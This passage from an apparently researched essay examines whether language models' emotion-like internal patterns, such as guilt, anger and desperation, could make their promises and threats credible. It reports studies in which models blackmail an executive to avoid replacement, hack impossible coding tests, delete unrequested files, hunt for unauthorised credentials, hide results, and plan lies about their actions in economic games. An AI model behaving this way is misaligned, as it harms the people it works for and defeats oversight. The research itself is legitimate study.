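One of the 171 directions is for "guilty", and it makes words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed" more likely. In the checks, it responded to a user who had forgotten his mother's birthday and felt terrible because she found out he had been at a party. This shows the model can recognize guilt in someone else's situation. For guilt to make the model's own promises credible, the direction would also have to respond when the model itself has done wrong.

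The closest evidence is in the system card (a long safety report) that Anthropic published in April 2026 for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, an early version of the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it considered emptying them instead. As it did, an internal pattern that the researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, but the model emptied the files anyway. This was a valid solution and hardly a betrayal, but a pattern that becomes active when a model considers doing something wrong, yet doesn't stop it, resembles a weak conscience. Anthropic found something similar in the later Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless actions while its internal activity indicates that it is aware they are transgressive.

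The evidence about what triggers anger is a little better. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the Sonnet 4.5 study, describes a user asking for help to increase engagement among young, low-income people who spend heavily. The "angry" direction was active throughout the model's reasoning about this request. The request targeted other people rather than the model, but anger on behalf of others can also deter wrongdoing if it leads to action.

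### How long the patterns last

The directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions, and they may return to Claude's own when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence that a mood persists in the model's activity the way a person can stay angry all afternoon.

However, a language model can draw on earlier parts of a conversation as it writes each new word. In one experiment, a user said that married life had been either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words in both versions. When the model was about to reply, activation along the "happy" direction was still higher in the "good" version. A broken promise could therefore keep affecting a model as long as it remains in the text. A new conversation would start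 without it, unless someone carried over a record of it.

A model's distress can build up within a conversation. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) asked models questions, including impossible number puzzles, and rejected every answer. Over eight rounds, the average frustration of one of Google's Gemma models rose from 1.5 on a ten-point scale in the first reply to 5.5 in the last. When the researchers had models continue a reply that was already highly distressed, none recovered consistently. Guilt should end once the wrong has been put right, but the models had no way to put anything right, so we don't know whether making amends would have ended the distress.

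Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a stored record is not enough for emotions such as gratitude and shame. Gratitude creates an obligation because someone remembers being helped and counts the debt as their own, and shame requires a past that belongs to the person and a standing they can lose. A model that retrieves a note about a broken promise may treat it as just more text. Zare suggests checking whether such a memory changes the model's later commitments without the model being told to restate them. An investor, however, would only need the note to lead to repayment every time.

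Engineers can also control how long an emotional state such as anger lasts by tracking it outside the model. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes agents with a separate record of their emotional state that changes only gradually. Agents with a moderate amount of this inertia recovered from a disturbance over several turns, but those with too much stayed in one emotion even when the situation had changed.

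### What happens when the patterns are stronger

The best-known steering experiment involved blackmail. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change was having an affair. In a set of such scenarios, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the rate to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero. Anthropic says the released model rarely behaves like this.

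Moderately amplifying the anger pattern increased blackmail, but strongly amplifying it made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left the executive with nothing to gain by keeping the assistant. Hirshleifer argued that anger makes threats useful because it depends on what the other person does. Here the researchers set the strength of the anger themselves, so it couldn't fade if the executive gave in. Anger that arose in the ordinary way might respond better to what the executive did. The experiment shows that a strong enough anger pattern can override a model's strategy, which is necessary for retaliation against its own interests, but a threat also needs anger that stops when the other side complies.

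Desperation also made the model less reliable by making it more likely to cheat. The researchers set coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. There, the model found that the test lists all shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" direction rose with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had worked. Amplifying this direction increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, and amplifying "calm" reduced it. People with a conscience often feel worse after cheating, and the discomfort can lead them to confess, but desperation can't have that effect if it ends when the cheat succeeds.

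Calm can also make a model less safe. Amplifying "peaceful" or "relaxed" made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked it to delete. Amplifying frustration or paranoia made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions.

The same report contains the best evidence that something like a conscience can outweigh a model's goal. In one session, the model was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use. When the researchers amplified a pattern for "unsafe and risky code", the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate amplification of such patterns increased the misbehaviour, and only strong amplification suppressed it. Anthropic attributes the refusals to a "guilt/refusal circuit", but "guilt" is a guess. The three emotion directions most similar to the unsafe-code pattern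 were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", and even these were only slightly similar.

Without steering, induced anger seems to have little effect on choices. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four small models imagine an infuriating scene and then choose cards from four decks, two of which paid well at first but lost money overall. Anger had no lasting effect on average, though in one model, GPT-oss-20b, it significantly reduced the tendency to switch to better decks after a bad start. Costly retaliation also involves disregarding losses, but this game didn't test retaliation because nobody had wronged the model. *Outraged AI* (2025) examines more directly whether models will pay to punish unfairness.

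### The objection that a concept is not an emotion

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that Anthropic found concepts of emotions in Claude, not emotions. When people become afraid, their attention narrows, they decide faster and their bodies prepare to act, and these changes last as long as the fear does. Guilt similarly motivates people to make amends. Claude's emotion patterns influence what it writes next, as any other feature of the context would, but Goldenberg and Gross see no sign that they reorganize how it processes information. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, and they accept that a group of people can share a collective fear. They would count a model as having emotions if its emotion patterns produced sustained changes in attention, decision speed and motivation.

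They also point out that human brain studies have not found a consistent signature for each emotion. The same emotion produces different activity in different people and situations, so a single, stable "fear" direction in a model looks to them more like the learned meaning of a word than an emotion.

Some later findings support this interpretation. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the story method on a version of Google's Gemma 2 trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. The emotion directions were arranged much as they were in Claude. An emotion's position along the main axis of this arrangement correlated at 0.72 with how pleasant people rate it. The correlation was still 0.48 in the numbers that represent single words before the model has processed any sentence. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*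 (2026) found a similar axis in two other models. A model that has never acted as an assistant has no promises of its own to break, so this arrangement probably comes from language. However, Hollowell did not test steering, which provides the main evidence that Claude's patterns work like emotions.

In *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* (The Transmitter, 2026), the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares the disagreement to how we use the word "memory". A laptop has memory because it stores information for later use, although it doesn't experience remembering. Rust thinks a word other than "emotion" might prevent confusion, but she doesn't find a good one.

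An investor needs only a reliable disposition, whichever word for it is right, and a pattern that looked the same every time would even be easier to check than a human emotion. But the objection that nothing in the model is sustained over time matters for promises, because a long time may pass between making a promise and keeping it.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that a direction labelled "desperate" may track a situation, such as having few options left, rather than an emotion, because human writers describe situations in emotional language. The paper cites an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Measured desperation rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. Measured hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. That rise is odd if the patterns work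 like emotions, because the model had achieved nothing, but it makes sense if they track the situation of someone presenting finished work.

Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which the model hid what it had done. In one, it widened a confidence interval to make its result look less suspicious. Anthropic's report describes patterns for concealment and manipulation in these episodes but gives no readings for the emotion directions. If those directions were flat while the concealment patterns were strong, anyone watching for guilt or desperation would miss the deception. A "guilty" direction might also represent that someone has done wrong without causing the model to make amends, and strengthening it would then not make the model's promises any safer. The forum post *When Emotion Descriptors Fail* adds that some of these patterns may serve purposes with no clear human equivalent, so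 their labels could mislead people.

### Telling agents that they feel guilty

Another approach is to supply guilt from outside the model. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model into a simulated world where each used one unit of power per turn and had to survive for 13 turns. Each turn, they could draw up to 5 units from a shared battery or take 10 from a forbidden grid that, according to their instructions, supplied hospitals and homes. Even in the scarcest version, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery.

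The researchers chose two of the worst offenders among 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 2.5 72B, and gave each agent a guilt score that rose whenever it used the grid. When the score passed a certain level, the agent received a message that began "I feel a strong sense of guilt" and mentioned an impulse to correct the mistake. A second score, for satisfaction, rose when agents helped each other. Under scarcity, Gemini's use of the grid fell from 69% of turns to 15%, and Qwen's from 60% to 13%. After offending, agents apologized, invited others to talk and sometimes gave power away.

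No instruction asked for apologies or gifts, so Mohammadi and Yavari present these repairs as spontaneous. But the program told the agents that they felt guilty and wanted to make amends, and language models are good at continuing a story in character. Putting moral and emotional directives into the initial instructions often worked about as well, measured by the average number of times each group used the grid.

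| Power supply | Model | Directives in the instructions | Guilt and satisfaction messages | Messages plus a memory of past guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Gemini | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Scarce | Qwen | 20.8 | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Medium | Gemini | 7.3 | 6.5 | 4.7 |
| Medium | Qwen | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Plentiful | Gemini | 2.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Plentiful | Qwen | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The messages worked much better than the directives only for Qwen when power was scarce, and somewhat worse for both models when it was plentiful. Adding a memory of past guilt helped in every case, which suggests that persistence matters more than announcing an emotion.

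Some agents that had received only the directives planned to use the grid first and make up for it later. The guilt messages prevented this planning because they arrived only after an offence, but for the same reason they couldn't make an agent's first promise credible. The guilt-prone players in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations had the same weakness, since they all cheated once before they reformed.

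### Who can see the emotion and who can remove it

A model's words are a poor guide to its internal patterns. When researchers suppressed the "calm" pattern in Sonnet 4.5, it cheated with outbursts in capital letters. When they amplified the "desperate" pattern, it cheated just as much, but its reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A developer can measure these patterns directly, while an outside investor usually sees only the text. Anthropic suggests monitoring the patterns as an early warning of misbehaviour.

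Fake remorse might fool other models even more easily than it fools people. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding remorse to the description of an act made models judge the act more acceptable, but did not systematically shift people's judgements. The models were judging described acts, not choosing partners, so this is only indirect evidence that an apology would win their trust.

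Developers can also remove an emotional tendency with little training. After Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers, the share of its replies that showed high frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%. Measurements of the model's activity suggested that its internal distress had fallen too. Nobody has reported trying this on guilt, but an owner losing money because a model kept its promises would have a reason to. Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotions may teach it to hide them instead. With guilt, the opposite result would be worse for an investor, because the model could keep apologizing after its owner had removed whatever once made it repay the investor.

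The table scores both kinds of evidence against the five tests.

| Test | Patterns found inside models | Guilt supplied as text |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong sets it off | Partly. There are single examples for guilt and anger, but no systematic test with a model's own broken promises | Yes, but only for the one offence the designers chose |
| It lasts until the model acts | Not by itself, though earlier text can revive it | Only while the program keeps sending or storing the messages |
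| It outweighs the payoff | Sometimes, when researchers amplify it | Often, but agents still offended |
| Others can detect it | Developers can, but people who see only the text can't do so reliably | Only people who can inspect the program |
| The owner can't switch it off | No | No |

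## Do language models keep their promises?

An investor can also look at what a model does after it makes a promise, whatever its internal patterns amount to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six games, each played once in groups of three to five. In the prompt, the researchers gave the model the rules, the action it had publicly announced and the other players' announced actions, then asked what it would actually do. They covered every combination of announcements, asked each question five times and took the most common answer.

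On average, the models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of cases. Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, had the lowest rate at 29.4%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest at 68.2%. These rates mean little unless we know how often a player who ignored the announcements would break them, which is easy to work out for one of the six games.

### The diner's dilemma

Five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. Each can order an $8 dish that they value at $10 or a $2 dish that they value at $5.

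| What the five order | Someone who ordered expensive ends with | Someone who ordered cheap ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | – | $3.00 |
| One expensive, four cheap | $6.80 | $1.80 |
| Four expensive, one cheap | $3.20 | −$1.80 |
| All expensive | $2.00 | – |

A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill, of which she pays only $1.20. She gains $3.80 whatever the others order, and each of them loses $1.20. Five selfish diners end up with $2 each when they could have had $3, so they would all benefit if they could credibly promise to order the cheap dish.

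A player who always orders the expensive dish, whatever she announced, breaks every "cheap" announcement and keeps every "expensive" one. Each model faced 12 cases of each kind across the three group sizes, and the study's tables imply the following counts.

| Model | "Cheap" announcements broken, out of 12 | "Expensive" announcements broken, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano (each) | 12 | 0 |
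| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 6 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 12 |

The nine models together ordered the cheap dish in 25 of the 108 cases where they had announced it, and in 27 of the 108 where they had announced the expensive one. On average, then, they were no more likely to order the cheap dish after announcing it. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B ordered it more often after announcing it, and with 12 cases each the differences could be chance. Llama nearly always ordered the cheap dish, whichever dish it had announced, so its announcement didn't help the other diners predict its order.

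The same thing happened in a game where players choose how many of their five tokens to put into a shared pool. Contributing nothing always pays best, and a player who always does so breaks five of the six possible announcements, or 83%, which is the share that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in this game, but it may just have been repeating the number in its prompt rather than honoring a promise. In another game, it usually stuck to its announced number even when changing it would have helped it and hurt nobody.

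Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements to see whether the models noticed they were breaking them. In about half of the cases, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. The share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign of unreflective payoff-seeking more than of deliberate deceit. If a model doesn't register that it made a promise, guilt about breaking the promise can't restrain it. This evidence is limited, however, because written reasoning can leave things out and some providers filter it before anyone outside sees it.

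### Breaches that hurt nobody

The models had made no promises themselves, which is a good reason not to read 56.6% as a rate of dishonesty. The researchers assigned the announcements and told each model that it had made them. This avoids a problem in the human experiments, where people who chose to promise may have been more honest to begin with. But someone who is told that she made a promise she can't remember may not feel very bound by it. Shi and colleagues expect models that break assigned announcements to break their own too, but that needed testing.

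The prompt also gave every model the goal of maximizing its final payout, so a model that ordered the expensive dish was following its instructions. The prompt included no instruction to keep its word. The other diners existed only as a line of text, so there was no one to let down.

Many of the breaches were also harmless or helpful. In one game, three fishermen share a lake, and if they catch more than nine fish between them, the lake collapses and all three get nothing. If a model has announced that it will catch two fish and the others have announced four each, keeping its word would bring the total to ten and collapse the lake. Catching one fish instead would save the lake, but it counts as a broken promise in the study. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when doing so was profitable and left the group no worse off, compared with 38.4% when it was profitable but harmed the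 group. Part of that gap comes from differences between the games, but it still suggests that some models weigh the harm.

### Promises the models made themselves

A follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models make their own announcements to real partners but kept the instruction to maximize the payout. Five agents played ten rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, heard the other announcements and then chose its action in secret. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score, which it could consult when planning the next round.

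The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | What makes it difficult | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | An expensive order raises everyone's bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Shared lake | Too large a catch ruins everyone | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
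| Volunteer's dilemma | Someone must give up $1 or all lose $5 | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Shared pool | Contributing nothing always pays best | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

None of the three models is simply honest or dishonest. Claude's perfect record in the last game is less impressive than it looks, because players in that game have no temptation to break their word. Each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice her own. If all five choose the maximum effort of 5, each earns 5, and anyone who drops to 4 earns only 4. Talk alone is enough to make a promise credible in such a game, as it was in Myerson's example of two players who both do best by being friendly. In the games where a model could gain by breaking an announcement, every model broke some.

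Shi and colleagues call a breach premeditated if the agent had privately planned a different action from the one it then announced. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's breaches in the diner's dilemma were premeditated. It planned to order the expensive dish, announced the cheap one and then ordered the expensive one. In the volunteer's dilemma, only 4.5% of its breaches were premeditated, and it mostly switched actions after hearing what the others intended. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The plans are also only text the model generates, and may not reveal what drives its final choice.

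The difference affects what could fix the problem. A trustee who means to repay but later weakens needs a conscience at the moment of temptation. If the trustee never meant to repay, it would need to be reluctant to lie when making the promise. Many contestants on *Golden Balls* seemed to have this reluctance, choosing words vague enough to excuse them later, but GPT-5.2 showed none in the diner's dilemma.

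Some models became more honest as the rounds went on. In the diner's dilemma, Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. They kept ordering the expensive dish, and their earnings stayed at $2, but they mostly stopped claiming that they wouldn't order it. GPT-5.2's agents did much the same with the shared pool, where the share of announcements they broke fell from 97% to 5% while they earned about what players get when nobody contributes.

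Claude's record with the shared pool is more encouraging. Its breaches fell from 100% to 8% while average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, which implies that by the end each agent was contributing about two of its five tokens. The reputation account would also predict this increase in both promise-keeping and cooperation, since the agents kept scores on each other and the prompts didn't say when the game would end.

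Llama's agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in the diner's dilemma, slightly more than GPT-5.2's, because they kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned $2.99 each, almost the most the group could get. A count of broken promises would rank the two models together, although GPT-5.2's agents cheated and Llama's cooperated after announcing that they wouldn't. Even so, Llama's agents gave each other average trust scores barely above the minimum.

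### When one model takes another at its word

Shi and colleagues also put different models in the same group. A single Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of $0.82 per round, while the others earned $2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. These earnings are consistent with the majority almost always ordering the expensive dish, and Llama ordering the cheap one in about three rounds out of ten with GPT-5.2 and about half with Claude. A Claude agent among GPT-5.2 agents lost nothing, because all of them ordered the expensive dish.

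According to Shi and colleagues, Llama treats an announcement as binding, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. When the majority announced the cheap dish, Llama tended to order it and the majority didn't. Llama earned even less when it spoke last, because it relied too readily on the announcements it had just heard. Its earnings fell to $0.23 with GPT-5.2 and −$0.10 with Claude. The losses didn't shrink over ten rounds, even though Llama was shown the others' orders after each round.

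This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Two Llama agents in a group with three GPT-5.2 agents came out well ahead, earning $4.38 each. Llama agents playing among themselves also broke nearly all of their own announcements, so if Llama treats announcements as binding, it does so only for those of other agents. The gaps were much smaller in most of the other games. A safer conclusion is that models from different companies don't share an understanding of what an announcement means, and that nobody can predict from one model's behaviour how a mixed group will fare.

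How much a model relies on a promise may also depend on how honest it expects others to be. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured this expectation in 20 models with a trust game, in which an investor's money triples and a trustee decides how much to return. Each model saw how much trustees had returned in five earlier deals and predicted the share the next trustee would return. The researchers used the prediction to generate five new deals, showed them to the model, and repeated the process 30 times. Five deals are weak evidence, so the predictions drift towards what the model expected before it saw any deals.

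Human trustees return 37.2% of what they receive on average. They receive three times what the investor sends, so the investor breaks even if they return a third, and investing is only slightly profitable on average. An investor who expected them to return less than a third would keep his money. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human figures, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do.

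GPT-4.1 also predicted that trustees would return more to some investors than to others. Yan and colleagues estimate that it would predict that trustees return about 45% to an investor described as kind and highly competent, but 20% to one described as competent and cold. All these predictions are about people, and a model might predict quite different behavior if the trustee were another model.

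### Apologies and what follows them

A broken promise does less damage if the offender puts things right. In *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026), four models played a prisoner's dilemma in which they tried to avoid penalty points. In the standard version, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector got none and its partner got 10. The researchers scripted the first round. They told each model what it and its partner had supposedly just done, then asked whether it wanted to apologize. Each player saw the other's message before choosing its next move, and both players always ran on the same model. The study produced 8,640 records of these exchanges.

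Guilt should make someone apologize for their own wrongdoing and not for someone else's. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed this pattern closely, almost always apologizing when they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished less between the two cases. When it had information about an earlier round, it was only 14 percentage points more likely to apologize after cheating its partner than after being cheated. Mistral Large 3 apologized every time in both situations when it had no such information.

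In a second experiment, a model that apologized could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers the cases where a model had supposedly cheated a cooperative partner. The first two columns of figures come from the first experiment, which allowed only words, and the others come from the second.

| Model | Cooperated after apologizing in words | Partner cooperated | Paid compensation | Cooperated after paying | Partner cooperated |
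|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized and then changed their behavior, as a person with a conscience might. Mistral's apologies were a poor guide to its next move. After both players had defected, it cooperated 49% of the time if it apologized and 94% if it didn't.

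Apologies with compensation were no more reliable than apologies without it. Rosenstock and O'Connor's models suggest that an apology is easier to believe when it requires some sacrifice, but when Claude apologized with compensation, both it and its partner then cooperated in only 3 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 16 when it apologized without compensation. These numbers are small, and giving up points was not a real sacrifice, because the experiment ended after the next move and the points had no value. Mistral always gave compensation, but its partner almost never cooperated in return.

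Some of the models' messages contained explicit promises. In one exchange, Gemini wrote that it would choose the cooperative option next, and it did. In another, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected against a partner who had agreed. Ufeoshi and colleagues avoid calling this deception, and one of their examples shows why. Claude recommended option A as a way to cooperate, although A meant defecting. An agent that has mixed up the labels can break its promise without intending to, but its partner loses as much as if it had done so deliberately.

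### Whether training can make a reliable disposition

If models don't keep their word by default, developers might train them to. But a model that has learned to repay investors in one kind of deal may not repay them in another. No one in these studies trained a model to keep promises, but Anthropic has examined this problem with other kinds of misconduct.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas, which it did 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to around 3%. Both sets of examples closely resembled the test, and training of this kind did not reduce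 misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

Another, much smaller set of examples worked equally well. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the model never had to act in a dilemma itself. The resulting model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

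This gives some hope that a model could learn why promises matter and apply the lesson to deals it has never seen. Other results are less reassuring. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test scenario when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. People don't usually become less honest when called by the wrong name, and an investor would not want a trustee whose honesty depended on it. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model partly detached from the character it had learned to play and fell back on what it had learned from fiction about AIs.

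Good behaviour in tests can also hide differences that appear later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing how they ought to behave, then gave them identical training in behaving well. The models could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on first. Two trustees could likewise pass the same test of promise-keeping but behave differently in a situation it didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test, it almost never resorted to blackmail in that test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

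### Separating a commitment from a response to the prompt

We can't tell from the experiments so far whether a model that keeps its word has a disposition to do so or is reacting to how the question was phrased. A better experiment would measure how much a promise is worth to the model and check whether that amount holds when the wording changes.

Suppose a model plays the trustee, who can return 15 to the investor and keep 15, or keep everything. The researchers gradually raise the total until the model keeps it all. In half the runs, chosen at random, the model must first decide what it will do and promise the investor to do it. In the other half it says nothing. If the model keeps everything at any total above 30 when it has made no promise, but only once the total reaches 50 when it has promised to return 15, then breaking its word is as bad for it as losing 20. This measures the guilt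 cost *g* from the first trust game, whether or not the model feels anything.

The researchers would then repeat the measurement with the promise many pages back in the conversation, with the model under another name, and with an instruction to maximize its payout. They would also use tasks that don't resemble a textbook game, such as returning borrowed computing time. If *g* stays near 20, the model has something that works like a commitment. If *g* drops to zero when the prompt mentions payouts, the earlier honesty depended on the prompt's wording, and an investor who doesn't control the prompt can't rely on it.

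Another condition would check for mere repetition. As in Vanberg's experiment with students, some models would be told that they had a new partner, who had received the same promise from someone else. A model that was only continuing the text in front of it should keep that promise as often as its own. If it kept its own much more often, it would be treating the promise as an obligation it had taken on.

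## Do language models pay to punish unfairness?

An angry message from a language model is poor evidence that the model would accept a loss to retaliate. Researchers have therefore put models in games where a model lowers its own score by punishing another player.

### Punishing on someone else's behalf

The largest of these experiments, *Outraged AI*, by Hao Liu and colleagues, used a three-player game. The first player divides 30 points with the second, either equally or in his own favour, from 16–14 to 20–10. The third player is an onlooker with 10 points, who can keep them all or pay a set price of 0 to 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Each participant played the onlooker 60 times, once for every combination of split and price, with a new pair of players each time.

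Liu and colleagues gave this task to 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and to GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. For each person, they created one agent per model, with a prompt that described the person's age, gender and psychological traits. The resulting 4,068 agents were only four models given different prompts.

All four models punished more than people did. After allowing for the split and the price, the odds that an agent punished were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became less equal, and less as the price rose. The models punished much more at a 16–14 split than at 15–15, but their punishment stayed about level as the split became more unequal. The price also affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher. The two models that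 reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people than the other two.

A punisher who ignores the price is more frightening, because a divider can't escape by waiting until punishment is expensive. A divider who keeps 20 does better than one who shares equally only if the chance of punishment is below one in four. Ignoring the size of the offence is less useful, because if 16–14 brings the same punishment as 20–10, a divider who has decided to be unfair might as well take 20. It is also wasteful, since an onlooker who pays 9 to punish a 16–14 split destroys 25 points because the divider took one point more than an equal share.

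We can't infer from the models' indifference to price that they would spend a budget they needed on punishing unfairness. A model could do nothing with the points it kept, whereas people's points were worth real money, though only 0.01 yuan each.

These models are also old; the newest is a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found a similar all-or-nothing pattern in Claude, which decided how much money to give someone after reading about a judgement that person had made. Claude always gave 15 cents when the judgement was egalitarian and nothing when the judgement followed the statistics. The median person gave the same amounts, but GPT-4o consistently gave 15 cents in both cases. Withholding a gift differs from paying to punish, so this result supports the sharp threshold but not the willingness to bear a loss.

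### Asking about feelings first

Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, once after seeing the split and again after deciding. In every model except GPT-3.5, unpleasant feelings predicted punishment more strongly than they did in people. As punishing became more expensive, feelings influenced people's decisions less but influenced the decisions of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 more. Anger would be a very good commitment device if it influenced decisions more when retaliation was expensive.

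A correlation between emotion ratings and punishment doesn't show that emotion causes punishment, so the researchers ran the game again without asking about feelings. Both people and models punished less. Asking about feelings affected o3-mini about as much as it affected people, and it affected the other three models more. Liu and colleagues conclude that something like an emotion guides the models' choices, and that patterns in the training text can't explain the result.

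If a model gives a very negative rating and then punishes, that doesn't show that anger caused the punishment. The rating becomes part of the text the model continues from, and human writing often links outrage with punishment, so the model may punish because such a passage usually continues that way. The ratings also don't distinguish anger from disgust or fear, which can be unpleasant and intense too.

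### Two ways of inducing an emotion

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced emotions in several openly available models, most of them small. One method was a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a person with a certain feeling, with a word such as "highly" to set its strength. The other was steering, the technique Anthropic's researchers used to amplify the anger pattern in Claude. At certain layers of the model, it replaces the internal activity *h* with

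*h* + β*v*/‖*v*‖,

where *v* is a direction that distinguishes emotional text from neutral text, and β sets how far to push the model along it.

Prompting and steering produced different kinds of reasoning. A model prompted to feel fear typically wrote that the user wanted it to act frightened, then reasoned about what a frightened person would choose. A steered model wrote as if it were frightened, with remarks about shaking. Prompting was hard to control, and even a prompt for "mild" fear made one model stop gambling almost entirely, however good the odds. Steering had more gradual effects, but they were smaller and less reliable, and steering too strongly made the model less responsive to the payoffs.

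When no emotion was induced, models that reasoned before answering usually chose between a gamble and a sure sum by expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. If they applied the same rule in an ultimatum game, they would accept any offer above zero. Better reasoning could therefore make a model's threats to reject low offers less credible, unless fairness also affects its choices.

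Tak and colleagues then offered the models less than half of a pot of $5 to $15. Sadness and disgust made most of the models refuse more often, as they do in people. The researchers did not test anger, the emotion that matters most for threats, in this game. In a separate task, anger tended to make reasoning models recommend harsher punishment for people who had caused harm, but the models gave up nothing by recommending it.

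Even the results for sadness and disgust may not reflect how the models decide, because a model told to be sad could be reproducing a known finding. Tak and colleagues suspect the results were so consistent because the ultimatum game is widely studied, and the training data probably include descriptions of how these emotions affect people's refusals.

### Experiments the models have read about

One way to detect memorized behaviour is to change a familiar game so that the familiar answer no longer gives the best result. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does this with an ultimatum game over 100 points. In the altered version, a responder who refused got 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should then refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. Twelve small models each received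 offers from 10 to 50 points in both versions.

| What happened to the offer below which the model refused | Models |
|---|---|
| It moved to where the new payoffs put it | 1 |
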